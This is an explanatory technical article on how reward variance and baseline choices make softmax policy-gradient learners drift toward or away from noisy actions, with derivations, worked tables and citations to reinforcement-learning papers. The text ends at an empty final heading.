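# How the reward variance of individual actions changes what policy-gradient learners prefer

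## Rewards, noise and the policy-gradient update

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner chooses actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its rewards. Policy-gradient methods do this by assigning a probability to each action and raising the probabilities of actions that are followed by high rewards. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and makes its moves more or less likely in proportion to those rewards. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) describes policy-gradient methods as a common way to train language models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. In that setting, an action is a whole written answer.

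Rewards are usually noisy, and some actions' rewards vary far more than others'. Economists call someone choosing between two options with equal means risk-averse if they prefer the less variable option, risk-seeking if they prefer the more variable one, and risk-neutral if they are indifferent. Policy-gradient learners have a risk-neutral objective, because they are trained to maximize mean reward, but their choices need not be risk-neutral.

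The simplest setting for studying this effect is a bandit problem, in which the learner picks one action from a fixed set each round and sees only that action's reward. Only what the learner has stored carries over between rounds. Two actions are enough here. The safe action always gives a reward of 0, and the risky action gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean reward of 0, so the learner has no reason to prefer either one based on mean reward.

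### The update rule

The policy is the set of probabilities with which the learner chooses each action. Write $p$ for the probability of the risky action, so that the safe action has probability $1-p$. The learner does not adjust these probabilities directly. It adjusts one number behind each action, the logit, written $\theta_R$ for risky and $\theta_S$ for safe, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

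$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_R}}{e^{\theta_R}+e^{\theta_S}}.$$

The probability $p$ depends only on the gap between the logits, $z=\theta_R-\theta_S$. Adding 1,000 to both logits leaves $p$ unchanged (McGill University lecture slides, 2023). In terms of $z$, the formula is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of zero gives the two actions equal probabilities, and a gap of 2 gives the risky action a probability of about 88 per cent.

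Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the rule that moves the logits, under the name REINFORCE. In each round the learner samples an action $A$ from its policy, observes the reward $r$, and changes the logit of every action $a$ as follows:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\,(r-b)\,(\mathbf{1}[A=a]-\pi_a).$$

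Here $\pi_a$ is the current probability of action $a$, and $\mathbf{1}[A=a]$ equals 1 for the action the learner took and 0 for every other. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The learner subtracts a reference value, the baseline $b$, from the reward $r$ to get the advantage $r-b$. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expands the name REINFORCE as "REward Increment = Non-negative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". These three factors are the learning rate, the advantage and the bracket at the end of the formula.

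*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that the logit of the chosen action moves by $\eta(1-\pi_a)$ times the advantage. For the same advantage, the logit of a chosen action with probability 0.1 therefore moves nine times as far as that of one with probability 0.9. The other logits move the opposite way, and the changes sum to zero. With two actions, the two logits change by equal and opposite amounts, so the gap $z$ moves by twice the change in either.

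### One update by hand

Suppose both logits start at 0, so $p = 0.5$, and the learner uses $\eta = 0.1$ with no baseline. If it picks the risky action and receives +1, the risky logit rises by $0.1 \times 1 \times (1-0.5) = 0.05$ and the safe logit falls by $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The gap between the logits is now 0.1, so the softmax gives the risky action a probability of about 0.525.

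If the risky action instead gives a reward of −1, the update changes sign, so the gap becomes −0.1 and the probability of choosing the risky action falls to about 0.475. If the learner picks the safe action, the reward of 0 makes the update zero.

A baseline alters the individual steps. With $b=0.5$, the safe action's payment of 0 becomes an advantage of −0.5, so choosing it now pushes its own logit down. The changes in the gap $z$ are:

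| What happens | Chance | Change in gap, $b=0$ | Change in gap, $b=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action pays +1 | 1/4 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Risky action pays −1 | 1/4 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Safe action pays 0 | 1/2 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0 | 0 |

The steps differ between the two columns and the averages don't. Both averages are zero, and this is no accident of the starting point.

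### Why the average step ignores variance

Let $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ be the mean rewards of any risky and any safe action. The risky logit can move in two ways. With probability $p$ the learner picks the risky action, and the logit then moves by $\eta(1-p)(\mu_R-b)$ on average. With probability $1-p$ the learner picks the safe action, and the risky logit then moves by $-\eta p(\mu_S-b)$ on average. Weighting each by its probability and adding gives

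$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_R] = \eta p(1-p)(\mu_R-b) - \eta p(1-p)(\mu_S-b) = \eta p(1-p)(\mu_R-\mu_S).$$

The baseline cancels in the expected update, leaving only the learning rate, the current probabilities and the difference in mean rewards. The safe logit's expected change is equal and opposite to the other logit's. The variance of either reward does not appear because the reward $r$ enters the update only as a multiplier, and the average of a fixed multiple of $r$ is the same multiple of the average of $r$. Replacing the rewards of ±1 with rewards of ±100 would therefore leave the expected step at zero.

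The result holds for any number of actions. The expected change in the logit of action $a$ is $\eta\pi_a(\mu_a-\bar\mu)$, where $\bar\mu$ is the mean reward under the current policy. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, gives every action its own mean and noise level, and the gradient of expected reward still contains only the means. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, assume even less. They let the distribution of an action's reward change with the history of play, as long as its mean stays fixed. Their baseline may depend on anything that happened before the current round, but not on the current action or its reward. A learner that clips its rewards, or divides them by a standard deviation computed from those same rewards, breaks the simple proportionality, so the proof does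 not cover it.

The update is therefore risk-neutral on average, but the learner takes sampled steps, and each step changes the policy from which it samples next. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) illustrates the difference between average and sampled steps for bandits with three actions. It adds noise of size one to the expected reward and draws one arrow for the policy's move after positive noise and another for its move after negative noise. In the safe-or-risky problem without a baseline, the expected step is zero everywhere, but noise alone still moves the policy every time the learner picks the risky action.

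That noise does not necessarily average out. Over many independent runs, the average of the gap $z$ stays at zero in every round because every expected step is zero. But the probability $p$ is a curved function of $z$, so steps that average to zero in $z$ can still shift the average of $p$. This shift, the second-order drift, is proportional to the square of the learning rate. The size of the steps also depends on $p$. At $\eta=0.1$, the mean squared change in the gap is 0.00324 when $p=0.1$ and 0.00036 when $p=0.9$. The learner at 0.9 tries the risky action nine times as often, but each trial moves the gap only a ninth as far. The squared change per trial is therefore 1/81 as large, which makes the mean squared change a ninth as large despite the extra trials.

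Proofs about these learners have to account for both the mean of the update step and the mean of its square. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the two separately for the step in the logit gap. Even when the mean step favors the better action, a run of unlucky draws can move the logits the other way, and only the bound on the square limits how far.

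### Three meanings of variance

Discussions of noise in policy gradients use "variance" to mean three different things, and a claim true of one is often false of another.

The reward variance of an action describes how much its reward varies from one choice of that action to the next. It is 1 for the risky action and 0 for the safe action. A risk-averse or risk-seeking chooser responds to this variance.

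The spread of mean rewards measures how much the actions differ in mean reward, with each action weighted by its probability. For two actions it equals $p(1-p)(\mu_R-\mu_S)^2$. For any number of actions, it is the sum over all pairs of the product of their probabilities and the squared difference between their mean rewards, an identity that Jia and Ouyang use in their proofs. The spread is signal because it is zero exactly when every expected logit step is zero. It is zero for the safe and the risky action.

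The variance of the gradient estimate is a property of the update. In the REINFORCE rule, the advantage times the bracket is a random vector with one entry per action, and its mean is the true gradient. *3. Excercise Sheet*, a problem set by Döring, Ferdinand and Klein for a course at the University of Mannheim, defines the variance of this vector as its mean squared length minus the squared length of its mean. This variance depends on the rewards, but also on the baseline, the current policy and the random choice of action.

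Three small problems pull these apart. All the values below are for equal probabilities and no baseline.

| Payments | Reward variance | Spread of means | Variance of gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action ±1, safe action 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| One action always +1, the other always −1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both actions always +1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the middle row, the learner receives +1 half the time and −1 half the time, just as it would from the risky action alone, so a log of rewards without the actions could not be used to distinguish the two. But the middle problem is very easy to learn, because rewarding the good action and punishing the bad one push the logits in the same direction by the same amount, and the gradient estimate therefore has no variance. In the bottom row, the reward is always 1 and there is nothing to learn, but the update still moves the policy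 toward whichever action the learner picked. Subtracting a baseline of 1 removes this effect entirely.

Most work on "variance reduction" concerns the variance of the gradient estimate. Takashiro and colleagues, for example, report that a method with a new baseline cut gradient variance by an average of 77.4 per cent relative to an existing method while training the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The rewards for the model's answers were no less noisy. Such a result provides little evidence about whether the model leans toward answers with uncertain scores, although an action's reward variance does contribute to the variance of the gradient estimate. In Jia and Ouyang's two-action formula, the mean step does not depend on reward variance, but the size of the random step does, with each action's variance weighted by the other action's probability.

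### Four meanings of preference

"The learner prefers the risky action" is equally ambiguous. Most plainly, it means that the risky action has the higher logit, and the McGill slides call the logit itself a "preference". This describes one learner at one moment, and with two actions it means that $p$ is above one half. In the worked example, the learner prefers the risky action in this sense after a single lucky draw and the safe action after an unlucky one, so a preference of this kind doesn't show how the update rule treats risk.

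Learning about the rule requires looking across many runs, and a natural measure is the average probability of the risky action after a given number of rounds. The average logit is not a substitute. If a third of the runs have a logit gap of +4 and the rest have a gap of −2, the average gap is zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, but the average probability of the risky action is about 0.41.

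A different measure is the share of runs that end on the risky action, meaning that the policy has come to choose it nearly always. This share and the average probability of the risky action can fall on opposite sides of one half. If 40 runs out of 100 finish with the risky action at 0.95 and the other 60 finish with it at 0.25, its average probability is 0.53, but the safe action is ahead in most runs. The 60 have not fully settled, which is fairly common when training stops at a fixed time. The difference between the measures matters most when individual runs end with probabilities near 0 or 1. Lattimore constructs a bandit with two good actions whose means differ slightly and a larger group of bad ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, the learner effectively "picks a winner" between the two good actions at random. By the time it has discarded the bad ones, it chooses one of the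 good actions almost always, so an average probability near one half would describe none of the runs.

In the strictest sense, a learner prefers risk only if it will give up mean reward to take the risky action. When the means are equal, favouring the risky action loses no reward on average, so even a very weak preference can determine the outcome. If the safe action's reward is raised from 0 to 0.05 while the risky action's mean stays at 0, the learner loses 0.05 on average each time it chooses the risky action. The safe reward can be raised further until the learner no longer favours the risky action. The difference in means at that point is the risk premium, which measures the strength of the preference in units of reward.

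The difference in mean reward needed to offset the effect of noise depends on how that effect is measured. The difference that returns the average probability of each action to one half may not be the one that makes half the runs end on each action. It also depends on more than the learner itself. For two actions, Jia and Ouyang give the difference in means that exactly cancels the average effect of noise on the probability, and it changes with both the learning rate and the current policy.

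## Noise in one action and noise shared by all

A reward can vary because of the action the learner took, or because of something that would have changed the reward whatever it did. To separate these, write the reward for taking action $a$ as

$$r = \mu_a + C + \varepsilon_a.$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the action's mean reward, $C$ is a shock common to all actions in that round, and $\varepsilon_a$ is the action's own noise. Both kinds of noise have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the learner's choice. The common shock has variance $\sigma_C^2$, and action $a$'s own noise has variance $\sigma_a^2$. In the safe-or-risky problem, the only noise is the risky action's own.

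Suppose a language model writes several answers to one prompt, some short and some long. One grader is lenient on that prompt and adds two points to every answer, which is a common shock. Another grader scores short answers accurately but scores long ones three points too high or too low at random, so the noise affects only the long answers.

A third grader always scores long answers one point too high. This error is a bias, so it is part of $\mu_a$. Grading each long answer 100 times and averaging the scores would shrink the erratic grader's typical error from 3 points to 0.3, but leave the third grader's error at 1. A learner trained on the third grader's scores drifts toward long answers, and more data makes that drift more reliable. A fixed error that is the same for every answer does not change the average step, because that step depends only on differences between means.

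Whether an error is noise or bias can depend on how actions are defined. An automatic scorer that always gives the same text the same score makes a fixed error on each answer, which is a bias if each answer is a separate action. If the action is "write a long answer", the error varies between long answers and behaves as noise.

### One reward per update

For a learner with two actions and a constant baseline, the mean squared change in the logit gap is

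$$\mathbb{E}[(\Delta z)^2] = 4\eta^2p(1-p)\left[\sigma_C^2 + (1-p)\left(\sigma_R^2+(\mu_R-b)^2\right) + p\left(\sigma_S^2+(\mu_S-b)^2\right)\right].$$

The common shock adds the same amount whichever action is more likely. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma_C^2=1$, it adds 0.0036 at both $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, whereas the risky action's own noise adds nine times as much at $p=0.1$ as at $p=0.9$.

A common shock redrawn every round has the same effect on this learner as independent noise of the same distribution on every action. The learner observes only one reward per round, so it never observes the shock's effect on two actions at once. Shared noise therefore enlarges the learner's steps and affects both actions in the same way. Removing this noise requires extra information about the shock itself or about other rewards it affected.

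### Three kinds of baseline

Any baseline, however a designer builds it, has to pass the same test to leave the average step unchanged. Let $\bar b_R$ and $\bar b_S$ be the average values subtracted after the risky and the safe action. The expected change in the risky logit is then

$$\eta p(1-p)\left[(\mu_R-\mu_S)-(\bar b_R-\bar b_S)\right].$$

The baseline is unbiased if its average is the same after either action. Otherwise it subtracts part of the difference that the learner is supposed to learn.

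Subtracting a constant baseline removes neither the noise in one action's reward nor the noise shared by all actions, because subtracting a constant leaves a variance unchanged. It only shifts the average level of the reward, though the baseline's value can affect whether the learner commits to one action. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Roberts and Tedrake derive the same limit for a related method that adds random perturbations to a policy's parameters and observes the resulting cost. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the squared update along the true gradient with the squared update perpendicular to it. Even with the best baseline, which equals the expected cost, the variance of the measurement noise remains in the formula. With that baseline and ten parameters, the ratio is 1/3 when there is no measurement noise and falls toward 1/9, the value for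 a pure random walk, as the noise grows.

A baseline computed from the common shock can remove the noise that the shock adds. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that sends each arriving job to one of two servers. The best policy is to pick the shorter queue, but if a burst of large jobs follows a good choice, the queues build up and the choice looks bad. A baseline that took account of the jobs that arrived later made the variance of the gradient estimate 50 times lower than a baseline based on queue lengths alone, and raised test reward by 33 per cent. On simulated robots facing random wind, floating tiles or a moving target, such baselines improved test reward by between 25 per cent and a factor of three.

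Using later arrivals in the baseline causes no bias, even though the learner could not have known them when it acted. The baseline is a constant for any fixed sequence of arrivals, so it cancels from the average step, and it still cancels after averaging over sequences. This proof requires the arrivals to be independent of the action, given what the learner had observed. If good service instead attracted more customers, and raised the reward only in that way, a baseline that subtracts the effect of customer numbers would subtract the whole benefit of good service, and the average step would be zero.

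The third option needs no measurement of the shock. If one grader scores several answers to the same prompt, the learner can subtract the group's mean score. Take three short answers, A, B and C, and one long answer, D:

| | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Advantages | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | |
| Lenient grader adds 2 to all | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
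| Advantages | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | |
| Erratic grader adds 4 to D | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Advantages | −4 | −2 | 0 | +6 | |

The grader's leniency raises each score and the mean by the same 2 points, so it cancels when the learner subtracts the mean. It would still cancel if the learner then divided by the group's standard deviation, which the shift doesn't change. The 4-point error on D raises the mean by only 1 point, so D's advantage rises by 3 points and each other answer's falls by 1, and C no longer counts as better than average.

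Each answer's own score is part of the mean subtracted from it, which shortens the average step but does not change its direction. With $n$ answers, the resulting advantage is exactly $(n-1)/n$ times the advantage measured against the mean of the other answers, so the average step is a quarter shorter when $n=4$. Mao and colleagues keep a run's reward out of its own baseline by running the policy several times under one sequence of inputs and fitting the baseline for each half of the runs on the other half. If the grader's leniency changes from answer to answer, the group mean no longer cancels it, and it acts as noise in the individual answers, which makes the steps more variable without biasing them.

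### Baselines that depend on the action

The learner could instead subtract a separate guess $\varphi_a$ at each action's mean reward. This fails the test above whenever the guesses differ, so the learner has to add back $\eta p(1-p)(\varphi_R-\varphi_S)$, which it can compute from its own policy. Without this correction, perfect guesses would make the average step zero, however much better one action was.

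*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts, which come from visiting only some states, sampling only one action in each, and the random outcomes that follow a given action. The baseline affects only the second part, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline leaves an action's own noise unchanged. In the safe-or-risky problem, both actions have a mean reward of 0, so the perfect baseline is 0 for both and the update is the same as with no baseline.

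Several groups had nevertheless reported large gains from such baselines. Tucker and colleagues measured the three parts on simulated walking and running tasks. When the learner used the full sum of later rewards, outcome noise was much larger than the noise an action-dependent baseline could remove. With a smoother estimate of those rewards, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but the ones a network could learn were no better than ordinary baselines.

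Tucker and colleagues then read the published code and traced the reported gains to departures from the unbiased methods. The code for one method, Q-Prop, divided the reward term by its standard deviation but left the correction undivided. Suppose the risky action is better by 1, the baseline rates it as worse by 1, and the standard deviation is 4. The reward term should contribute 2 and the correction −1, for a total of 1. Dividing only the reward term gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the average step favours the worse action. Noisier rewards make the update depend more on the baseline's estimates. The bias helped in practice. Q-Prop outperformed a standard method on two of three tasks, and it lost its lead once Tucker and colleagues corrected the scaling.

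Another method's code fitted the baseline to a batch of rewards and then used it on the same batch, so a flexible enough network could match every reward and reduce all the advantages to zero. The tests mainly covered continuous control, where single actions rarely decide the outcome. Tucker and colleagues expect action-dependent baselines to be more useful where one action can have drastic consequences, such as stepping off a cliff.

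### Using hindsight to separate luck from skill

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes Alice, who plays a football match badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is very good. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an ordinary baseline is near 0, since Alice could not have known Megan's ability beforehand. The win therefore reinforces all of Alice's mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's ability, which became clear during the match, is close to 1, so the advantage is close to 0.

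The method is unbiased if the hindsight information is independent of the action, given what the learner knew when it acted. Megan's ability meets this condition because nothing Alice did affected it. The final score would not, and using it would make the baseline equal the reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. When the information is not independent of the action, Mesnard and colleagues multiply the baseline by the action's original probability divided by its probability in hindsight. This removes the bias as long as the hindsight information never rules out an action that the policy could have taken, but it can increase the variance. They also prove that a learned model of the outcome can supply suitable information if the model is perfect.

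A learner that sees the noise after acting can use a baseline to completely remove a shock common to all actions, but not noise that affects only one action. Suppose a coin decides whether the risky action's reward is +1 or −1, and the learner sees the coin afterwards even if it chose the safe action. When the reward is +1, the risky action is better by 1, and the average change in the gap is $2\eta p(1-p)$ for any baseline computed from the coin. When the reward is −1, the average change is $-2\eta p(1-p)$. The mean squared change therefore cannot fall below $4\eta^2p^2(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$ this floor is 0.0025, half the value without a baseline.

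A poorly chosen hindsight baseline can make the updates noisier. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the mean squared advantage does not rise when their condition holds, but the logit steps also depend on the action's probability. If the baseline is the expected reward given the coin, the mean squared change in the gap at $p=0.9$ rises from 0.00036 without a baseline to about 0.0026. This baseline moves noise onto the safe action, which the learner seldom picks but which changes the logits a lot when it does. Mao and colleagues derive a baseline that weights each action's reward by the squared size of the update it causes. In this example, their baseline reaches the floor of 0.000324.

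### Replacing the reward with an estimate

A learner can remove an action's own noise only by averaging it out. It can score the same action several times, or replace the sampled reward with an estimate of the action's mean reward, usually from a second learned function called a critic. If the critic's estimates were exact, the learner could compute the exact average step for all actions at once, and reward noise would disappear from the update.

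*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses averaging to divide credit among a sequence of actions. Its test problem has one branch where the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, and another where chance determines it, so the last action there deserves no credit. The method compares the recorded episode with versions in which some actions are replaced, keeping the recorded outcome wherever the situation and action are unchanged and drawing a new outcome elsewhere. It then divides the difference in total reward using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds to every possible group. The new reward is this credit averaged over episodes with the same situation and action, so lucky and unlucky outcomes on the chance branch cancel.

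Li and colleagues prove that the exact credits preserve the best policy and that estimates of those credits converge to the exact values with enough samples. Before then, estimation errors can bias the updates. After 25 trials of the risky action, for example, a simple average of its rewards has a typical error of 0.2. A learner that relies on this average takes smooth steps, but the error biases them in the same direction every round until new trials correct the estimate.

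### Weighting samples

Another approach keeps the sampled reward and gives noisy samples less weight. In *Episodic Risk-Sensitive Actor-Critic*, Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto train a robot whose costs vary more under some policies than others. They divide the learning rate by the estimated standard deviation of the cost at the current policy. The divisor is the same for every random variation the robot might try from that policy, so the division changes the length of the average step but not its direction. They report no comparison without the division, so its benefit is unclear.

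The result is different if the weight depends on the action sampled. With weights $w_R$ and $w_S$, the average change in the risky logit is

$$\eta p(1-p)\left[w_R(\mu_R-b)-w_S(\mu_S-b)\right].$$

Suppose both actions have a mean reward of 1, and the noisier, risky action has a weight of 0.5 while the safe one has a weight of 1. With a baseline of 0, the bracket equals −0.5 and the learner moves toward the safe action. With a baseline of 2, it equals +0.5 and the learner moves toward the risky one. A correction for noise that seems neutral can therefore create a risk preference in either direction, unless the baseline equals the actions' common mean.

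*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*) uses weights that depend on both an action's probability and its advantage. This is meant to stop rare bad actions from distorting the update, since the policy already avoids them. The method multiplies the advantage by the action's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) and maps the product to a weight between 0 and 1. Rare actions with large positive advantages get weights near 1, rare actions with large negative advantages get weights near 0, and very common actions get weights near 1/2.

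Osband's first proposition concerns a bandit with one correct action and at least two equally likely wrong ones. The weights keep the direction of the average step the same and reduce the variance perpendicular to it. With 100 actions, a 50 per cent error rate and a large batch, the average misalignment between the update and the true gradient falls to about 4 per cent of its usual value. If the wrong actions are not equally likely, the weights change the average direction slightly, but this bias vanishes as the policy concentrates on the correct action.

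The second proposition is about learning several problems at once, such as recognizing many different images. Ordinary policy gradients give more weight to problems that the policy already solves. Osband proves that the new weights move the average update closer to one that treats all the problems equally. This deliberate bias persists even with unlimited samples. In experiments on handwritten digits, where the only feedback was whether each guess was right, the method closed roughly half the gap to training with the correct labels. It also made fewer errors than the alternatives when small networks similar to language models learned to reverse sequences, and it was not the worst method on any of the 28 simulated control tasks.

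In Osband's bandits an action's reward never varies, so the noise that the method suppresses comes from the random choice of action. When rewards are noisy, the method can favor the risky action. In the safe-or-risky problem with no baseline, a reward of +1 from the risky action gets a weight of $1/(1+p)$, and a reward of −1 gets $p/(1+p)$. At $p=0.5$ the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so a gain counts twice as much as an equal loss. With $\eta=0.1$, this moves the gap toward the risky action by about 0.008 per round on average. The bias is proportional to the learning rate, while the second-order drift is proportional to its square.

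### Noise relative to signal

The same amount of noise does more harm when the average step is smaller. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, divide the variance of the gradient estimate by the squared length of the true gradient. They calculate this ratio for simulated control problems where the policy adds random variation to each action and the learner uses no baseline. The ratio typically rises as the policy approaches the best one, and it can grow without limit as the policy's random variation shrinks. In one test, a learner with exact gradients converged smoothly, while learners with sampled gradients oscillated near the optimum. In another, a single inaccurate step ruined a nearly optimal policy.

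Much of this noise is shared by all actions. In Han and Yang's formula for a one-step problem, the term that grows without limit comes from a part of the reward that depends only on the starting state. A baseline computed from the starting state could remove this term. Han and Yang leave baselines to future work, so their results describe the simplest form of REINFORCE rather than the methods most practitioners use.

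Their ratio varies from one policy to another, and in a bandit it also depends on which action is noisy. Let two actions differ in mean reward by 1. A common shock with variance 1 contributes $1/(p(1-p))$ to the ratio, while noise of the same variance in the risky action alone contributes $1/p$:

| Probability of risky action | Common shock | Risky action's own noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 100 |
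| 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 1.01 |

The shock common to both actions swamps the signal as the policy concentrates on either action, but noise in the risky action alone swamps it only as the policy concentrates on the safe action.

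## How reward variance shifts the probabilities of a softmax learner

The direction and size of the second-order drift depend on the average squared change in the logit gap per update and on the curvature of the softmax function.

### From the gap to the probability

Let $c_R = \sigma_R^2 + (\mu_R-b)^2$ be the mean squared advantage of the risky action, and define $c_S$ in the same way for the safe one. In this notation, the two averages already derived for the gap $z$ are

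$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = 2\eta p(1-p)(\mu_R-\mu_S), \qquad \mathbb{E}[(\Delta z)^2] = 4\eta^2p(1-p)\left[(1-p)c_R + p\,c_S\right].$$

A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in $p$ as the slope of the curve times the step, plus half the curvature times the squared step. The slope is $p(1-p)$ and the curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p] \approx 2\eta p^2(1-p)^2(\mu_R-\mu_S) + 2\eta^2p^2(1-p)^2(1-2p)\left[(1-p)c_R + p\,c_S\right].$$

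The first term shifts probability toward the better action. The second is the second-order drift, and its sign depends only on $1-2p$, since every other factor is positive. With two actions, reward noise therefore raises the average probability of the currently less likely action, even if the noise is in the other action's reward.

Suppose the means are equal, the baseline equals that mean, and only the risky action is noisy, with $\sigma_R=1$. The drift is about $+0.0117\eta^2$ at $p=0.1$ and $-0.0013\eta^2$ at $p=0.9$. If half of a large group of learners are at 0.1 and half are at 0.9, the group's average probability of the risky action rises, because the upward drift is nine times as large as the downward drift. If both actions have the same noise, the drift is about $+0.0130\eta^2$ at 0.1 and $-0.0130\eta^2$ at 0.9, which cancel in the group average. The numbers here and below are calculated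 from the update rule, not taken from published results.

A learner that starts at $p=0.5$ has no drift in its first round, but that round moves some runs above one half and others below it. In the second round, the upward drift of the runs below one half outweighs the downward drift of the runs above it, so the average probability of the risky action rises. With $\eta=1$ and rewards of ±1, this average is exactly 0.5 after one round and about 0.503 after two.

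### Why a rare noisy action gains

When a learner with $p=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$ tries the risky action, its logit gap moves up or down by 0.18. A good shock raises the probability to 0.1174 and an equally large bad one lowers it to 0.0849, so the gain of 0.0174 exceeds the loss of 0.0151. This happens because the softmax curve gets steeper as the gap rises when the probability is below one half, and an increase in the gap therefore changes the probability more than an equal decrease does.

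Above a probability of one half, the softmax curve flattens as it rises, so a bad shock lowers the probability more than an equally large good shock raises it. At $p=0.9$, the same reward noise moves the gap by only 0.02, and the probability falls by an average of about 0.000014 per trial.

The average shift is small compared with the scatter. At $p=0.1$, the average shift is about 0.0012 per trial of the risky action, while a single trial moves the probability by about 0.016. If the learner were restarted from the same policy each time, it would take nearly 800 trials for the average shift to reach twice its standard error.

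### The price of the drift

Suppose the risky action is worse than the safe one by $\delta$. Its average probability holds steady when the two terms in the expansion cancel. With the baseline close to both means and a noiseless safe action, this happens at

$$\delta = \eta(1-2p)(1-p)\sigma_R^2.$$

This is a risk premium for one step, in units of reward. For $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma_R=1$ it takes the following values:

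| Probability of risky action | Disadvantage that cancels the drift |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.097 |
| 0.10 | 0.072 |
| 0.25 | 0.038 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.013 |
| 0.90 | −0.008 |

At $p=0.1$, the risky action can be worse by about 0.07 and still gain probability on average. A direct calculation without the Taylor expansion confirms this. When the risky action is worse by exactly 0.07, its probability rises by an average of about 3 parts in a million per round, even though the logit gap shifts toward the better action, falling by an average of 0.00126.

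A negative entry means that the risky action's mean reward must be higher than the other action's by that amount for its probability to stay the same on average. This required difference is proportional to the learning rate, so every entry is ten times smaller at $\eta=0.01$, and it never exceeds $\eta$ times the variance. Jia and Ouyang's regret bound for two actions, which limits the total reward lost to wrong choices, assumes that $\eta$ times the larger variance is below the difference in means. This is therefore also the condition under which the drift cannot outweigh the signal at any value of $p$.

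A badly set baseline adds to the effect. If both actions have a mean reward of 1 and the learner uses no baseline, $c_R$ rises from 1 to 2 and $c_S$ from 0 to 1. At $p=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the break-even disadvantage roughly doubles, to about 0.15. The increase comes from the constant offset, which acts like noise common to both actions and pulls the average probability toward one half even when every reward is certain.

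### More than two actions

Two actions at equal probabilities are a special case, because softmax has no curvature at one half. With three or more equally likely actions, each has a probability below one half and the drift appears at once. For $k$ equally likely actions with equal means, and a baseline at that mean, the same expansion gives action $a$ an average change of

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\pi_a] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2k^2}\left(1-\frac{2}{k}\right)\left(\sigma_a^2-\overline{\sigma^2}\right),$$

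where $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance over all the actions. This formula is also derived here. To obtain it, note that an update from equal probabilities raises the chosen logit by $\eta$ times the advantage relative to all the others. If action $a$ is the one chosen, the curvature term for $\pi_a$ is proportional to $(1-1/k)(1-2/k)$; if another is chosen, it is proportional to $-(1/k)(1-2/k)$. Averaging over the choice leaves the difference between $a$'s own variance and the mean variance.

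An action gains probability if its rewards are noisier than average and loses probability if they are less noisy. Noise shared by all actions has no effect. For $k=2$, the formula correctly gives zero.

We can test the formula on a case with large steps. Let $k=3$ and $\eta=1$, and suppose one action gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability while the other two always give 0. All three actions start with probability one third. After the learner picks the noisy action, that action's probability becomes 0.576 or 0.155, which averages 0.366. The learner picks it a third of the time, so its probability rises by an average of 0.0108 per round. The formula gives 0.0123, which is only about 14 per cent too high despite the large step.

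If one action is noisy and the others all have the same probability, the drift favors the noisy action while its probability is below one half and works against it above one half, however many actions there are. Starting from equal probabilities, the noisy action therefore has much further to rise before the drift reverses when there are ten actions than when there are three. The premium at the start is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta(1-2/k)\sigma_a^2$, which is $\tfrac{1}{6}\eta\sigma_a^2$ for three actions and approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\sigma_a^2$ as the number of actions $k$ grows.

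Jia and Ouyang's continuous-time model contains a related quantity, the covariance between the noise in an action's logit and the noise in the reward. For action $a$, it is proportional to $\pi_a$ times the difference between $\sigma_a^2$ and the average variance under the policy, so it is zero when all the variances are equal. The logit of an action with above-average variance therefore tends to rise in the rounds when the learner is lucky. Finished runs with higher rewards would also lean further toward the noisy action, and someone comparing runs could easily conclude that the action was better even though its mean was no higher.

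### Which average moves

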